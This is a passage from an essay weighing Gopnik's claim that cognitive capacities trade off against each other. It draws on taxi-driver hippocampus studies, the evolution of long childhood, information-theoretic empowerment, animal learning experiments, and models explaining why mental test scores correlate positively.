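Studies of London taxi drivers come closest to showing a trade-off between capacities, because they follow the same adults before and after they learn a skill. To get a licence, drivers must memorise the layout of about 25,000 streets, which usually takes three or four years. Eleanor Maguire and colleagues reported in 2000 that the back (posterior) part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, was larger in the drivers than in other people, while the front (anterior) part was smaller.

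In 2006, Maguire, Katherine Woollett and Hugo Spiers compared taxi drivers with London bus drivers, who face similar traffic but follow fixed routes. The taxi drivers knew more about how London's landmarks relate to one another, but were worse at redrawing a complicated figure from memory after a delay. In later tests, taxi drivers also had trouble learning new associations between objects and places, but performed normally on many other memory tasks.

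Woollett and Maguire (2011) tested 79 trainee London taxi drivers at the start of training and again several years later, along with 31 men who did not train. Testing them twice helped check whether people who are bad at remembering figures are more likely to become taxi drivers in the first place. The groups had similar brains and memories at first. The 39 trainees who qualified gained volume in the posterior hippocampus, and those who failed did not. The successful trainees also became better at judging distances between London landmarks, but at the second test they were worse than the untrained men at recalling a complicated figure.

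This rules out most explanations based on who chooses the job. Disuse could still explain the result, since someone who spends years studying streets may get little practice at learning other visual material. However, the untrained men presumably didn't spend those years memorising abstract figures either. Drivers might also now try to remember a drawing as if it were a map, which could explain the result. The researchers didn't assign people to training at random, and a trainee who qualifies may differ from one who gives up in ways the first tests missed.

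It is also uncertain what the two skills compete for. In the original study, the smaller anterior hippocampus suggested that the posterior part had grown by displacing it, but the trainees who qualified showed only the growth. They may have filled some shared capacity for spatial memory without any visible shrinkage. If so, the skills compete for a limited resource, and a brain with more of it could support both. A small study of retired taxi drivers suggested that the brain difference and the memory deficit both lessen after people stop driving, which would mean that the deficit comes from maintaining the skill and is not permanent.

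Medical doctors, like taxi drivers, spend years memorising a great deal, but when Woollett, Maguire and Janice Glensman examined doctors in 2008, they found neither a larger posterior hippocampus nor a memory deficit. The taxi drivers' deficit therefore seems to come from learning a huge and detailed spatial layout, not from expertise in general.

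## Different capacities at different ages

One way to avoid the conflict between exploring and exploiting is to explore when young and exploit when grown, provided that somebody feeds the young while they explore. Gopnik thinks human childhood evolved as an extreme case of this arrangement, in which parents, grandparents and other carers support children through years of exploration.

### The cost of a long childhood

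Chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about age seven, according to estimates Gopnik cites, while children in foraging societies take at least 15 years. Much of what a young child eats goes to the brain. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the brain's share of resting energy use peaks at about two-thirds, around age four or five. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* gives an older estimate of 44% at age five, still about double the adult share. Kuzawa and colleagues also found that children's bodies grow most slowly when their brains need the most energy, which suggests that the brain and body growth compete for energy.

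Human mothers have babies at shorter intervals than our closest primate relatives do, so they often have several dependent children at once. They get help from fathers, other relatives and unrelated carers, and from grandmothers, who in our species live long after they stop having children. In 1997, Kristen Hawkes and colleagues reported that among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, children tended to gain more weight if their mothers spent more time gathering food. When a mother had a new baby, her older children's weight gain was instead correlated with the time their grandmother spent gathering.

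A long childhood is more worthwhile in a species that lives longer. Suppose a forager has 40 productive years ahead and could spend one of them learning. Learning increases her total output if it raises her output in each of the other 39 years by more than 2.6%. With 20 productive years ahead, the increase would have to exceed 5.3%. Humans live about 20 years longer than chimpanzees, so they have more time to use what they learn as children. The same reasoning applies to the slot-machine game, where a new arm is worth trying only if enough pulls remain.

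Bees divide exploring and exploiting between individuals. Gopnik points out that dividing them between ages instead avoids freeloaders, because the same individual explores as a child and benefits as an adult. A species could also do without much exploration. Chickens, for example, hatch with elaborate but narrow abilities, use them competently and mature quickly. Gopnik expects this strategy to work well in a predictable environment, but thinks a long childhood is more useful in a variable one. She thinks humans have faced a lot of variation, partly because climates changed and partly because people keep moving to new places and changing the ones they live in.

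Young animals of many species explore more than adults, and protection seems to encourage this. Gopnik describes a task in which young rats prefer a cue that leads to a shock over an uninformative cue, while adult rats do the opposite. The young rats are especially likely to approach the shock cue when their mother is present, and researchers have since found a similar pattern in preschool children. Young spotted hyenas in the wild were less wary of a puzzle box than adults were, worked at it for longer and tried more ways of opening it.

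An adult hyena may be wary because nobody would feed it if it got hurt, so these studies don't show that adults have lost any ability to explore. Gopnik's argument requires some such loss, or at least some difficulty in switching back to exploration. If a brain could easily alternate between exploring and exploiting, and do both well, there would be much less reason to concentrate exploration in childhood. The length of human childhood is some evidence that switching is hard, but only if childhood became long because of exploration.

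### Other explanations for long childhoods

Gopnik acknowledges that a long childhood might be a by-product. A larger brain might take longer to build, or long lives might have evolved for some other reason and stretched out development, with a larger brain as one result.

The first of these can't explain all of childhood. The brain reaches its adult volume at around age six, according to *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations*, and foragers' children depend on others for at least nine more years. However, the brain is still changing during much of that time. For example, the insulation of nerve fibres continues rapidly until about age ten. Kuzawa's findings also suggest that the body has to catch up in size after the brain's demand for energy falls. An eight-year-old may therefore be dependent partly because of being small, regardless of mental ability.

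Hillard Kaplan and colleagues think childhood is long because hunting and gathering take so long to learn. In support of this, Jeremy Koster and colleagues found in 2020 that hunters in 40 places reached peak skill between the ages of 30 and 35 on average, long after they were fully grown. But practice seems to matter less for some other tasks. Nicholas Blurton Jones and Frank Marlowe reported in 2002 that Hadza people who had spent years away at boarding school could dig up tubers about as well as those who had stayed at home.

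On Kaplan's view, a child can be an apprentice who thinks like an adult but knows less, whereas Gopnik thinks the child's mind works differently. Both views predict long childhoods in species with a lot to learn, and both fit the calculation about productive years, so we can't use the life-history facts to choose between them. That leaves the laboratory comparisons of children and adults, whose results are mixed.

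Other researchers, such as Sarah Hrdy and Judith Burkart, emphasise social skills, arguing that human children had to become good at winning the attention of several carers. Childhood may also have lengthened for one of these reasons and then become useful for another. Gopnik could then be right about what childhood does now but wrong about why it evolved.

### Two meanings of empowerment

Gopnik later added old age as a third stage, devoted to care, or empowering others. *Three Intelligences*, Wonderfest's notice for one of her lectures, credits human success to the combination of all three stages. *Do we ever stop being curious?*, a University of Melbourne podcast episode with Gopnik, treats caregiving as a form of intelligence that becomes more important in later life.

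UCTV's *Three Ages, Three Ways of Thinking* explains empowerment as a stronger link between what you do and what happens next, with a wide range of actions still available. This is a different idea, which concerns people's control over their surroundings and comes from research on artificial agents.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it with information theory:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

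Here A is the agent's action and S is what the agent senses afterwards. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, the average amount an observer would learn about the action from seeing only the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If every action has one certain outcome, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can reach.

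Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, a paper that Gopnik co-wrote, illustrate the idea with light controls. With some invented numbers, the comparison looks like this:

| Control | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| A switch with two positions | 1 bit |
| The same switch, if it does the opposite 10% of the time | 0.53 bits |
| A dial with eight brightness levels | 3 bits |
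| A dial that sets one of eight levels at random | 0 bits |

The random dial produces as much variety as the good one, but the person turning it has no control over the result. An agent that seeks empowerment would therefore ignore it, while one that seeks novelty might play with it forever.

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Salge and colleagues give the example that most people would choose to own a corkscrew even if they had no bottle to open. They say their measure is not designed to make an agent explore. An agent with plenty of control can be satisfied while knowing little about the rest of its environment. Yiu and colleagues are more optimistic about learning, because they think the best way to gain control is to find out what causes what.

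This technical sense of the word has no special connection to old age. The evidence that Yiu and colleagues review is mostly about babies. In studies from the 1970s, three-month-olds with a ribbon tied from one foot to a mobile learned to move it by kicking. Babies in similar studies smiled and cooed when their actions had an effect, but not when the same thing happened regardless of what they did. More recently, researchers found that babies alternated between kicking and keeping still, which gives them less movement to watch but shows them what their kicking does.

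Yiu and colleagues then tested 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults, whose average age was 28. Participants watched three machines that turned a star into another star. One machine always produced the same size, one matched the size to the slot the star went into, and one produced random sizes. Participants then chose a slot to make new things, such as an extra small star or hats of a given size. Finally, they said which machine they would keep for work and which for play.

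| Choice | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Correct slot for an extra small star | 46% | 81% |
| Correct slots for hats | 56% | 87% |
| Kept the controllable machine with varied results for work | 49% | 75% |
| Kept the same machine for play | 31% | 59% |

Adults were better than children at using control and more attracted to it. When choosing a machine for play, children spread their choices about evenly over the three machines, so many of them were happy with one they couldn't control. Yiu and colleagues note that children's interest in the random machine may reflect a liking for new information or just noisier answers. Either way, the results don't suggest that people give up one capacity to gain another, and they don't cover the elderly.

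### Care in old age

The two meanings of empowerment can be connected. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures how much control a person has while a robot is also acting, so the person's empowerment depends on how the robot behaves. We can apply the same measure to a carer. Suppose a small girl can't reach any of four toys on a shelf. She has 2 bits of control over which one she gets if her grandfather hands down whichever toy she points to, but none if he always hands down his own favourite.

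This gives "empowering others" a precise meaning, but it isn't the same as care. A stair gate reduces what a toddler can do today but may increase what the child can do next year, so whether it empowers the child depends on how far ahead we look. It also depends on which outcomes we count, since a box of matches would let the toddler bring about many new ones. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes in its definition a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the future the agent wants to control. Someone has to choose the sensor, and choosing it well is probably a large part of a carer's skill.

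There is good evidence that older relatives help children survive. Mirkka Lahdenperä and colleagues reported in 2004 that women in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland and Canada had about two extra grandchildren for every ten years they lived past 50. Killer whales are one of the few other species in which females live long after they stop breeding. Lauren Brent and colleagues found in 2015 that older female killer whales tend to lead their groups, especially when salmon are scarce. This fits the idea that the old pass on knowledge, though leading other whales isn't quite the same as teaching them.

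Old people may specialise in care because they give up less food by doing it, even if they are no better at it than younger adults. Suppose a mother can gather 10 kilograms of food a day and a grandmother 6, and that they are equally good with children. If one of them has to stay at home, the family has more food when the grandmother does. The fact that old people specialise in care therefore doesn't show that they have a greater capacity for it, or that gaining that capacity made them worse at anything.

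Younger adults also do much of the childcare, during the years that Gopnik's scheme assigns to exploiting. Parents who hunt or farm all day and put their children to bed in the evening use both capacities within a few hours. There is some evidence that motivation changes with age. A 2021 meta-analysis by Sparrow, Swirsky and colleagues found that older adults behave more altruistically than younger ones in experiments, but generosity is a preference rather than a capacity, and older people may have more to give. To support the third part of the scheme, researchers would need to measure how well people of different ages teach a child something they all know equally well. I don't know of a study that does this and also tests whether the best teachers have lost some other ability.

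### When abilities peak

On Mindscape, Gopnik criticised treating a 35-year-old psychologist or philosopher as the height of intelligence. Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine's 2015 study of the ages at which cognitive abilities peak supports her criticism. They analysed online tests taken by about 48,500 people, along with older results from standard intelligence and memory tests.

| Ability | Approximate age at peak |
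|---|---|
| Speed at matching symbols to digits | 18 or 19 |
| Short-term memory | 25, with a decline from about 35 |
| Judging emotions from photographs of eyes | 40s or 50s |
| Vocabulary | Late 60s or early 70s |

People's cognitive abilities peak at different ages. A typical 35-year-old processes information more slowly than a student but has decades of vocabulary growth ahead. If a single quantity alone determined these abilities, they should rise and fall together.

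However, abilities can peak at different ages without any trade-off. Ageing could slow the brain while reading adds new words, even if neither process affects the other. Each age group also consisted of different people, with different schooling, so some of the late peak in vocabulary may reflect when they were born.

Michael Ramscar and colleagues argued in 2014 that knowledge slows people down. They trained computer models on increasing amounts of text, and the models that had learned more words took longer to recognise them, much as older people do. This would be a trade-off between knowing a lot and finding it quickly, but that trade-off is unlikely to be the main reason people slow down, because children get much faster during the years when they learn most of their words. It's also hard to see why a large vocabulary would slow someone who only has to press a button when a light comes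 on.

The peak ages don't clearly support the three-part scheme either. None of these tests measures exploration. Skill at judging emotions might help with care, but it peaks in middle age and declines slowly afterwards.

### Learning and its costs in other animals

Researchers can breed animals, but not people, for better learning and see what gets worse. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki let fruit flies lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained bitter quinine. They later offered the flies both jellies without quinine and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the one that had not been bitter. From about the fifteenth generation, the flies were clearly better at avoiding the fruit that had been bitter (*Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, 2002).

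In 2003, Mery and Kawecki reported that the larvae of flies bred for learning competed less well when food was short. Joep Burger and colleagues found in 2008 that flies bred for learning had lives about 15% shorter than others, and that flies bred for long lives learned less well. Because the weaker larvae and shorter lives appeared after selection for learning, they are better evidence of a trade-off than a correlation between individuals would be. But this trade-off was between learning and hardiness or lifespan. Mery and Kawecki found the opposite of a trade-off between cognitive capacities, because the flies evolved both faster learning and better memory.

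Gopnik cites a similar trade-off in butterflies. In work by Emilie Snell-Rood and colleagues on cabbage whites, the individuals that rely more on learning have fewer young and take longer to develop. This fits Gopnik's view that learning goes with a slow life history. Again, though, the trade-off is between learning and reproduction, and someone who believes intelligence is a single quantity can accept that more of it means fewer young.

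De Russi, Gatto and colleagues (2026) report a conflict between learning speed and flexibility in *Cognitive individual differences are key in the network of trait covariance*. They caught 24 young tench, a freshwater fish, and taught them which arm of a T-shaped maze led back to their home tank. They then switched the arms to see how quickly the fish could relearn. The fish that had learned faster at first were slower to relearn.

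The scoring alone could produce some of this result. De Russi and colleagues defined flexibility as the number of days a fish saved the second time, divided by the number it took the first time. If two fish both relearn in five days, but one first learned in two days and the other in eight, their flexibility scores are −1.5 and 0.38, so the fast learner looks much less flexible. The researchers also compared the raw numbers of days, which avoids this problem, and the correlation was still negative, at −0.45.

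That is suggestive, but the sample was small, and 14 measures give 91 possible pairs, so we would expect four or five significant correlations by chance. De Russi and colleagues found nine. Memory of the maze two months later was unrelated to either learning or flexibility, which is some evidence that the three are separate capacities.

De Russi and colleagues suggest that some of the tench may have grown up in more predictable places than others. They cite an experiment in which guppies raised in stable surroundings learned better but were less flexible than guppies raised in changing ones. Because researchers controlled the surroundings, this is stronger evidence than the tench provide. A fish seems to adapt early to one kind of world at the expense of another. As with the adults and the blicket machine, the difference could lie mostly in what the fish expect, since a guppy that has seldom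 seen anything change has good reason to doubt that the reward has moved.

If intelligence generally brought power, cleverer animals should also tend to survive and reproduce better than others of their species. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 reported relationships between cognitive performance and survival or reproduction, from 26 species. Of these, 149 were not significant, 48 were positive and 14 were negative. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the negative cases came from the energy cognition uses, trade-offs with other capacities or some advantage in learning slowly. The many null results are weak evidence that cognition doesn't matter, because a test in a cage may miss the skills an animal needs in the wild, and success in one breeding season is a poor guide to success over a long life. Still, animals that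 did well on the tests had no strong or consistent advantage.

### Did humans trade memory for language?

The best-known claim about an evolved trade-off in the human mind is based on the performance of a chimpanzee called Ayumu. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa (2007) showed Ayumu and university students five numerals on a touchscreen, covered the numerals with white squares, and had them touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals were visible for about a fifth of a second, Ayumu was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for the students. Matsuzawa suggested that our ancestors had this kind of memory and lost it as they evolved language.

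Ayumu had practised the task far more than the students. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns gave two people extensive practice, and they became as accurate as Ayumu. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson got a similar result with two students in 2010. Age may also have mattered, because Ayumu was young and did better than his mother, Ai, who had worked with numerals for many years. No one can test the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees to see whether it had a memory like Ayumu's.

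These replies are based on very few people, and Ayumu may still have learned the task more easily than a human would. But the people who matched Ayumu did so through practice and could still talk, which shouldn't have been possible if humans had traded this memory for language.

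## Why scores on mental tests rise together

Psychologists have compared people's scores on mental tests for more than a century, and they almost always find that people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to be better than average at arithmetic, at puzzles with shapes and at repeating lists of digits. Krakauer (2026) writes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that this pattern, called the positive manifold, holds across different sets of tests, populations and cultures. It is the strongest evidence against Gopnik's argument, because if gaining one capacity generally meant losing another, people who did well on one test should often do badly on others.

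### From correlations to a g factor

Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), described the pattern among boys at an English preparatory school. He had their exam ranks in four subjects, adjusted for age, and a ranking of their musical talent, and he tested how small a difference in pitch they could hear. All 15 correlations between these six measures were positive. Even pitch discrimination correlated with the school subjects, at 0.45 to 0.66, among the 22 boys who took music lessons.

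The table gives the correlations between four of the measures.

| | French | Mathematics | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics | | | 0.51 |

To extract a g factor, we suppose that each measure reflects one shared quantity plus something of its own. A measure's loading is its correlation with the shared quantity. If nothing else connects the measures, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. We can then work out the loading of classics from three correlations, because the loadings of French and mathematics cancel:

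(loading of classics)² = (0.83 × 0.70) / 0.67 = 0.87

The loading for classics is the square root of this, 0.93. The same method gives 0.89 for French and 0.75 for mathematics. Three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings, so testing the model requires a fourth measure, such as music. Music's correlation with classics implies a loading of 0.68. The model then predicts that music will correlate 0.60 with French and 0.51 with mathematics. Spearman observed 0.57 and 0.51, so a single factor fits these four measures well.

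Squaring a subject's loading gives the share of the differences between boys in that subject that the factor accounts for. This share ranges from 46% in music to 87% in classics and averages 67%. Modern tests have less in common than these school subjects did. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* puts the g factor's usual share at 40–60%.

A g factor is mostly a summary of the positive correlations between tests, not a further discovery. For example, if ten tests all correlate at 0.4 with one another, the weighted total that captures the most variance will capture 46% of it, whatever produced the correlations. Krakauer cites research with a more impressive result, in which g factors from independently constructed sets of tests correlated above 0.95 with one another. A person's g score therefore depends little on which of the usual tests they take.

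Spearman attributed the correlations to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", which leaves open whether there is one cause or several. He made a bolder claim about the senses, concluding from data on 24 village children that general intelligence and a general ability to tell sensations apart coincide completely. The raw correlation was 0.38, and one of his corrections for measurement error raised it to 1.01. No true correlation can exceed 1, so this result mainly shows how imprecise the corrections were.

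### What the g factor predicts

Ian Deary and colleagues reported in 2007 that, among more than 70,000 English children, g at age 11 correlated 0.81 with general exam performance at 16. This fits Gopnik's remark that IQ tests mostly measure how well people do at school. But g also predicts job performance, income, health and lifespan, so it must measure more than a talent for exams.

These other relationships are weaker. The standard estimate of the correlation with job performance was 0.51 for many years, until Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31 in 2022. At that level, test scores account for about 10% of the differences in job performance between workers. Some of the link with health may arise because people with high scores tend to get more education and better-paid jobs. The evidence shows that g is useful for predicting ordinary success, but little of it concerns power over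 other people.

### Thurstone and Gardner

In 1938, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone analysed 56 tests taken by students at the University of Chicago. He concluded that people have several primary mental abilities, such as verbal fluency, spatial visualisation and perceptual speed, and no general one. However, his method required the abilities to be uncorrelated. When he and Thelma Thurstone later tested schoolchildren and dropped this requirement, the abilities correlated positively, and a general factor emerged from those correlations.

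*Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) explains that a hierarchy can reconcile Thurstone with Spearman. John Carroll proposed one in 1993 after reanalysing more than 400 datasets. It has g at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. Thurstone was therefore right that abilities are distinct but wrong that they are independent. This supports the first step of Gopnik's argument, a step few people dispute.

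Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, published in 1983, proposed separate intelligences for areas such as language, music, space and relationships with other people. He relied less on test scores than on evidence such as prodigies and people who had lost one ability through brain damage while keeping others. The theory became popular with teachers, but psychologists who study test scores have mostly rejected it.

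Beth Visser and colleagues tested Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences in 2006 by giving 200 adults two tests for each of his eight proposed intelligences. Most of the tests of language, logic, space, nature and understanding others loaded substantially on a general factor, while the tests of music, bodily skill and self-knowledge loaded less on it. Gardner objected that many of the tests relied on language and logic even when meant to measure something else. That may be true, but nobody has produced a set of tests on which his intelligences are independent.

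Many people can be better at one subject than another even when scores in the two are positively correlated. Spearman noted that the best musician at the school was far from the top academically. Music and classics had a correlation of 0.63, which means that about 28% of boys who are above average in music will be below average in classics, assuming that both follow a bell curve. Striking individual cases are therefore equally weak evidence for separate intelligences and for a trade-off.

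Replacing one intelligence with seven or eight also keeps much of the original theory. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors' Introduction to the Special Issue "Network Psychometrics in Action"*, class both theories as modifications of the g-factor theory, whose basic idea is that hidden traits produce the scores. The three explanations that follow the common-cause explanation do not assume that the general factor is such a trait.

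### A real common cause

A general factor can be interpreted as a common cause of test scores or as a summary of them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the two interpretations with thermometers and economic indexes. Several cheap thermometers all read higher in a warm room than in a cold one because the temperature affects them all. An economic index summarises many figures that tend to move together, but it doesn't cause any company to succeed.

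On the common-cause account, g is like temperature, a single quantity that affects many different measurements. This is the simplest explanation of why such different tests agree, and it best supports the single-quantity view. Researchers have proposed various causes, including mental energy, brain speed and working memory capacity. Van der Maas and colleagues object that none of these has won general acceptance after a century of research. This objection is fair but not decisive, because biologists had good evidence that parents pass on discrete hereditary factors long before anyone knew what genes were made of.

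A more basic problem is that g describes differences between people, while the common-cause theory, as *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* notes, treats it as something at work within each person. The general factor is much weaker in people's day-to-day variation, which suggests that a pattern across people need not hold within each person. If everyone had the same working memory, it would contribute nothing to g, even if every test depended on it. Conversely, van der Maas and colleagues point out that hours of training may explain why some people play chess better than others without explaining how anyone plays chess.

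### Overlapping processes

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that correlations like Spearman's could arise without any general factor. He supposed that the mind has many small, independent elements, and that each test draws on a sample of them.

Suppose there are 1,000 elements, which vary equally from person to person, and a score is the sum of the elements a test uses. One test uses a random 640 of them and another uses a random 360. They will share about 230, which gives a correlation of:

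230 / √(640 × 360) = 0.48

The correlation between the two tests is the product of 0.8 and 0.6, the square roots of the shares of elements that the tests use. A researcher who knew nothing about the elements would find a general factor, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 for the two tests. But nothing in the mind would correspond to that factor, and a high g would mean only that someone is fortunate in many small and unrelated ways.

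Hans Eysenck and Arthur Jensen, who both defended g, criticised this theory. They said that some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should use few elements, and that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are clearly related but often correlate only modestly. They added that brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, which is odd if every ability draws on elements from all over the brain. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that all these observations are reliable.

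Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway revised Thomson's idea in 2016. Their process overlap theory drops the assumption that tests sample all elements equally, as *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains. Tests draw on general processes, such as those involved in executive control, more often than on specific ones, such as those for handling words or shapes. Damage to a specific process can therefore lower scores on one kind of test without affecting scores on the others.

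The general processes act as a bottleneck. Suppose a person solves a problem only if a general process and a specific process both succeed, and the person's specific processes for words and for shapes each succeed 90% of the time. If the general process also succeeds 90% of the time, the person will solve 81% of verbal problems and 81% of spatial problems. If it succeeds only 50% of the time, both figures fall to 45%. Verbal and spatial scores therefore rise and fall together, although the specific processes are unrelated.

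*Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* favours this theory partly because it would make testing fairer. Fairness is a reason to design tests around the theory, but it is not evidence that minds work this way. The theory also comes fairly close to proposing a common cause, since it holds that a handful of executive processes affect nearly every score. Its defenders reply that there are several such processes and that different tests use different ones.

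The theory is still useful to Gopnik, because she thinks executive control gets in the way of exploring. If scores rise together largely because nearly every test rewards executive control, scores on a task where control is a hindrance might not rise with the others.

### Capacities that help each other grow

Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006, called mutualism. Capacities may start out unrelated but help each other to develop. A child who knows more words can follow more explanations, for example, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more words. The equation comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from one another:

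dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of capacity i, dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing, aᵢ sets the speed of growth, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach on its own. Mᵢⱼ is how much capacity j helps it, and the sum is over all the other capacities. The first part of the equation describes growth that slows as the capacity approaches its limit, and the second part adds the help. When growth stops, each capacity has reached:

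xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Suppose a child has only two capacities, vocabulary and reasoning, and each raises the other by 0.2 times its own level. A child whose limits without this help are both 10 ends up with 12.5 in each. If another child has a limit of 12 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning, vocabulary reaches 14.6 and reasoning reaches 12.9. The second child reasons better only because of a larger vocabulary. If the two limits vary equally and independently across children, the final scores have a correlation of 0.38.

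In this model, the limits on different capacities are unrelated, so no single quantity produces the correlation between test scores. Yet van der Maas and colleagues show that if all capacities help one another equally, the pattern of scores is exactly what a single common cause would produce. We therefore can't choose between the two theories from correlations measured at one point in time. Genes and surroundings both affect each limit in the model, so people could inherit differences in g without inheriting any general capacity.

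Following people over time gives a better test. Rogier Kievit and colleagues did this with people in late adolescence and early adulthood in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (2017). People who started with better vocabularies improved more in reasoning, and people who started with better reasoning improved more in vocabulary. The effects were small, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.14. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight.

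These results favour mutualism over the alternatives the researchers tested. But nobody changed the children's vocabularies experimentally, so something else, such as a talkative family, could have improved both skills at different times. Gilles Gignac has objected that the g factor seems stable from about age three, whereas mutualism should make it grow stronger through childhood. Van der Maas and Kees-Jan Kan have disputed his reasoning.

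The model also allows some capacities to hinder each other, so a mild trade-off can exist even when all the correlations are positive (a positive manifold). Suppose that two capacities hinder each other with a strength of 0.2, and that each also helps, and is helped by, a third with a strength of 0.4. If the three limits vary equally and independently, the first two capacities have a correlation of 0.04, and each has a correlation of 0.59 with the third. Yet raising the first capacity's limit by 10 raises that capacity by about 12 and lowers the second by about 0.6.

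The sampling, process overlap and mutualism theories each show that a g factor doesn't require a single underlying quantity. A g factor therefore doesn't refute Gopnik's conclusion that no such quantity exists. But the theories don't support her reason for that conclusion, which is that capacities trade off against one another. In these theories, capacities rise together because they share parts or help one another, which is close to the opposite of a trade-off. If mutualism is right, improving one capacity would usually improve the rest, and a mind could become better at nearly everything without having more of any single quantity.

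### Trade-offs hidden by differences in resources

Biologists have faced a similar puzzle. An animal that puts more energy into breeding should have less for staying alive, but in many populations the animals that breed most also survive best. In 1986, Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained that this can happen because animals differ both in how much energy they acquire and in how they allocate it.

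We can apply their model to two mental capacities, A and B. Each person has resources R and gives a share p to A and the rest to B:

A = pR and B = (1 − p)R

For any one person with fixed resources, every unit that A gains is a unit that B loses. Across people, the sign of the relation depends on what varies more. If R and p are independent and the average share is one half, the covariance, which has the same sign as the correlation, is:

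0.25 × var(R) − var(p) × E(R²)

Here var is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) and E(R²) is the average of R squared. Differences in resources raise the covariance, because a person with more can give more to both, while differences in allocation lower it. The table assumes that R averages 100.

| Standard deviation of R | Standard deviation of p | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
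| 20 | 0.05 | +74 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.1 | −4 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.05 | −19 | −0.60 |
| 5 | 0.1 | −94 | −0.88 |

The trade-off is equally strict in every row, but the correlation ranges from clearly positive to strongly negative. As with the typists described by Naefgen and Gaschler, a positive correlation across people doesn't rule out a trade-off within each person.

Spearman noticed that correlations between subjects were smaller among students at Columbia University than among his schoolboys. He suggested that each university student concentrates on the subjects that serve his main purpose. In this model, that means p varies more among the university students. R also varies less among them, because a selective university admits few people with very low R. Both differences lower the correlation.

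Trade-offs are even easier to miss when many capacities compete. If ten capacities share a fixed total, a person who gives more to one can take a little from each of the other nine. Even if everyone has the same total, the average correlation between the capacities is only −0.11 when they vary equally. Fairly small differences between people's totals would make it positive.

The model shows that trade-offs can be real even though test scores rise together. But this result depends on assuming that people differ in R, which behaves much like a general quantity of intelligence, as drift (v) did in the model of speed and accuracy.

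Gopnik could reply that R might be sleep, health, good schooling or spare time, which nobody would call intelligence. Different pairs of capacities might also compete for different resources, such as attention in one case and memory in another. But nearly all scores would rise together only if people with plenty of one resource tended to have plenty of the others, and then we could again rank people roughly on a single scale. The trade-offs would still be real, but she could not infer from them that there is no general quantity.

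Subtracting the general factor from people's scores can create a negative correlation even between capacities that never compete. If one person scores 60 and 40 on two tests, subtracting the person's average leaves +10 and −10, and the two remainders will always be opposites. To reveal a hidden trade-off, researchers have to separately measure the resource the capacities might compete for, or change how people allocate it, as years of learning London's streets seem to do.

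### What the tests leave out

Conventional tests give people little chance to explore. In the widely used Wechsler tests, people define words, copy patterns with blocks and repeat digits. The examiner sets the goal, supplies the materials and already knows the right answers, so the person taking the test never has to decide what is worth finding out. Pothos and Widdows describe a similar bias in the history of testing, which came to emphasise written answers to prearranged questions. A positive manifold among such tests therefore can't show whether people who score well on them are also good at exploring.

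Tests of divergent thinking, which ask for many unusual ideas, come somewhat closer. A 2021 meta-analysis by Anne Gerwig and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.25 between these tests and intelligence. This is weaker than most correlations between standard tests, which suggests that coming up with ideas is partly a separate capacity. But both this correlation and the one with openness that Cowen raised are positive.

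There is also some evidence from animals. Louis Matzel and colleagues reported in 2003 that mice that did well on one learning task tended to do well on others, with a single factor accounting for 38% of the variance across five tasks. In 2006 they found that the better learners also explored more. If exploring simply conflicted with other capacities, we would expect better learners to explore less. However, the mice that explored more did not necessarily explore well, and differences in health or energy between mice could hide a conflict within each mouse.

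The positive manifold mainly concerns people of similar ages. Spearman adjusted his rankings for age, and an IQ score compares a person with others of the same age. Gopnik's main claim, however, is about how minds change as they grow up. Four-year-olds discovered the combination rule for the blicket machine more often than adults did, although adults would easily beat them on vocabulary or arithmetic. If we pooled the two groups, success with the machine would probably correlate negatively with vocabulary and arithmetic scores. But among four-year-olds alone, the children with the largest vocabularies might still be the best at working out the machine.

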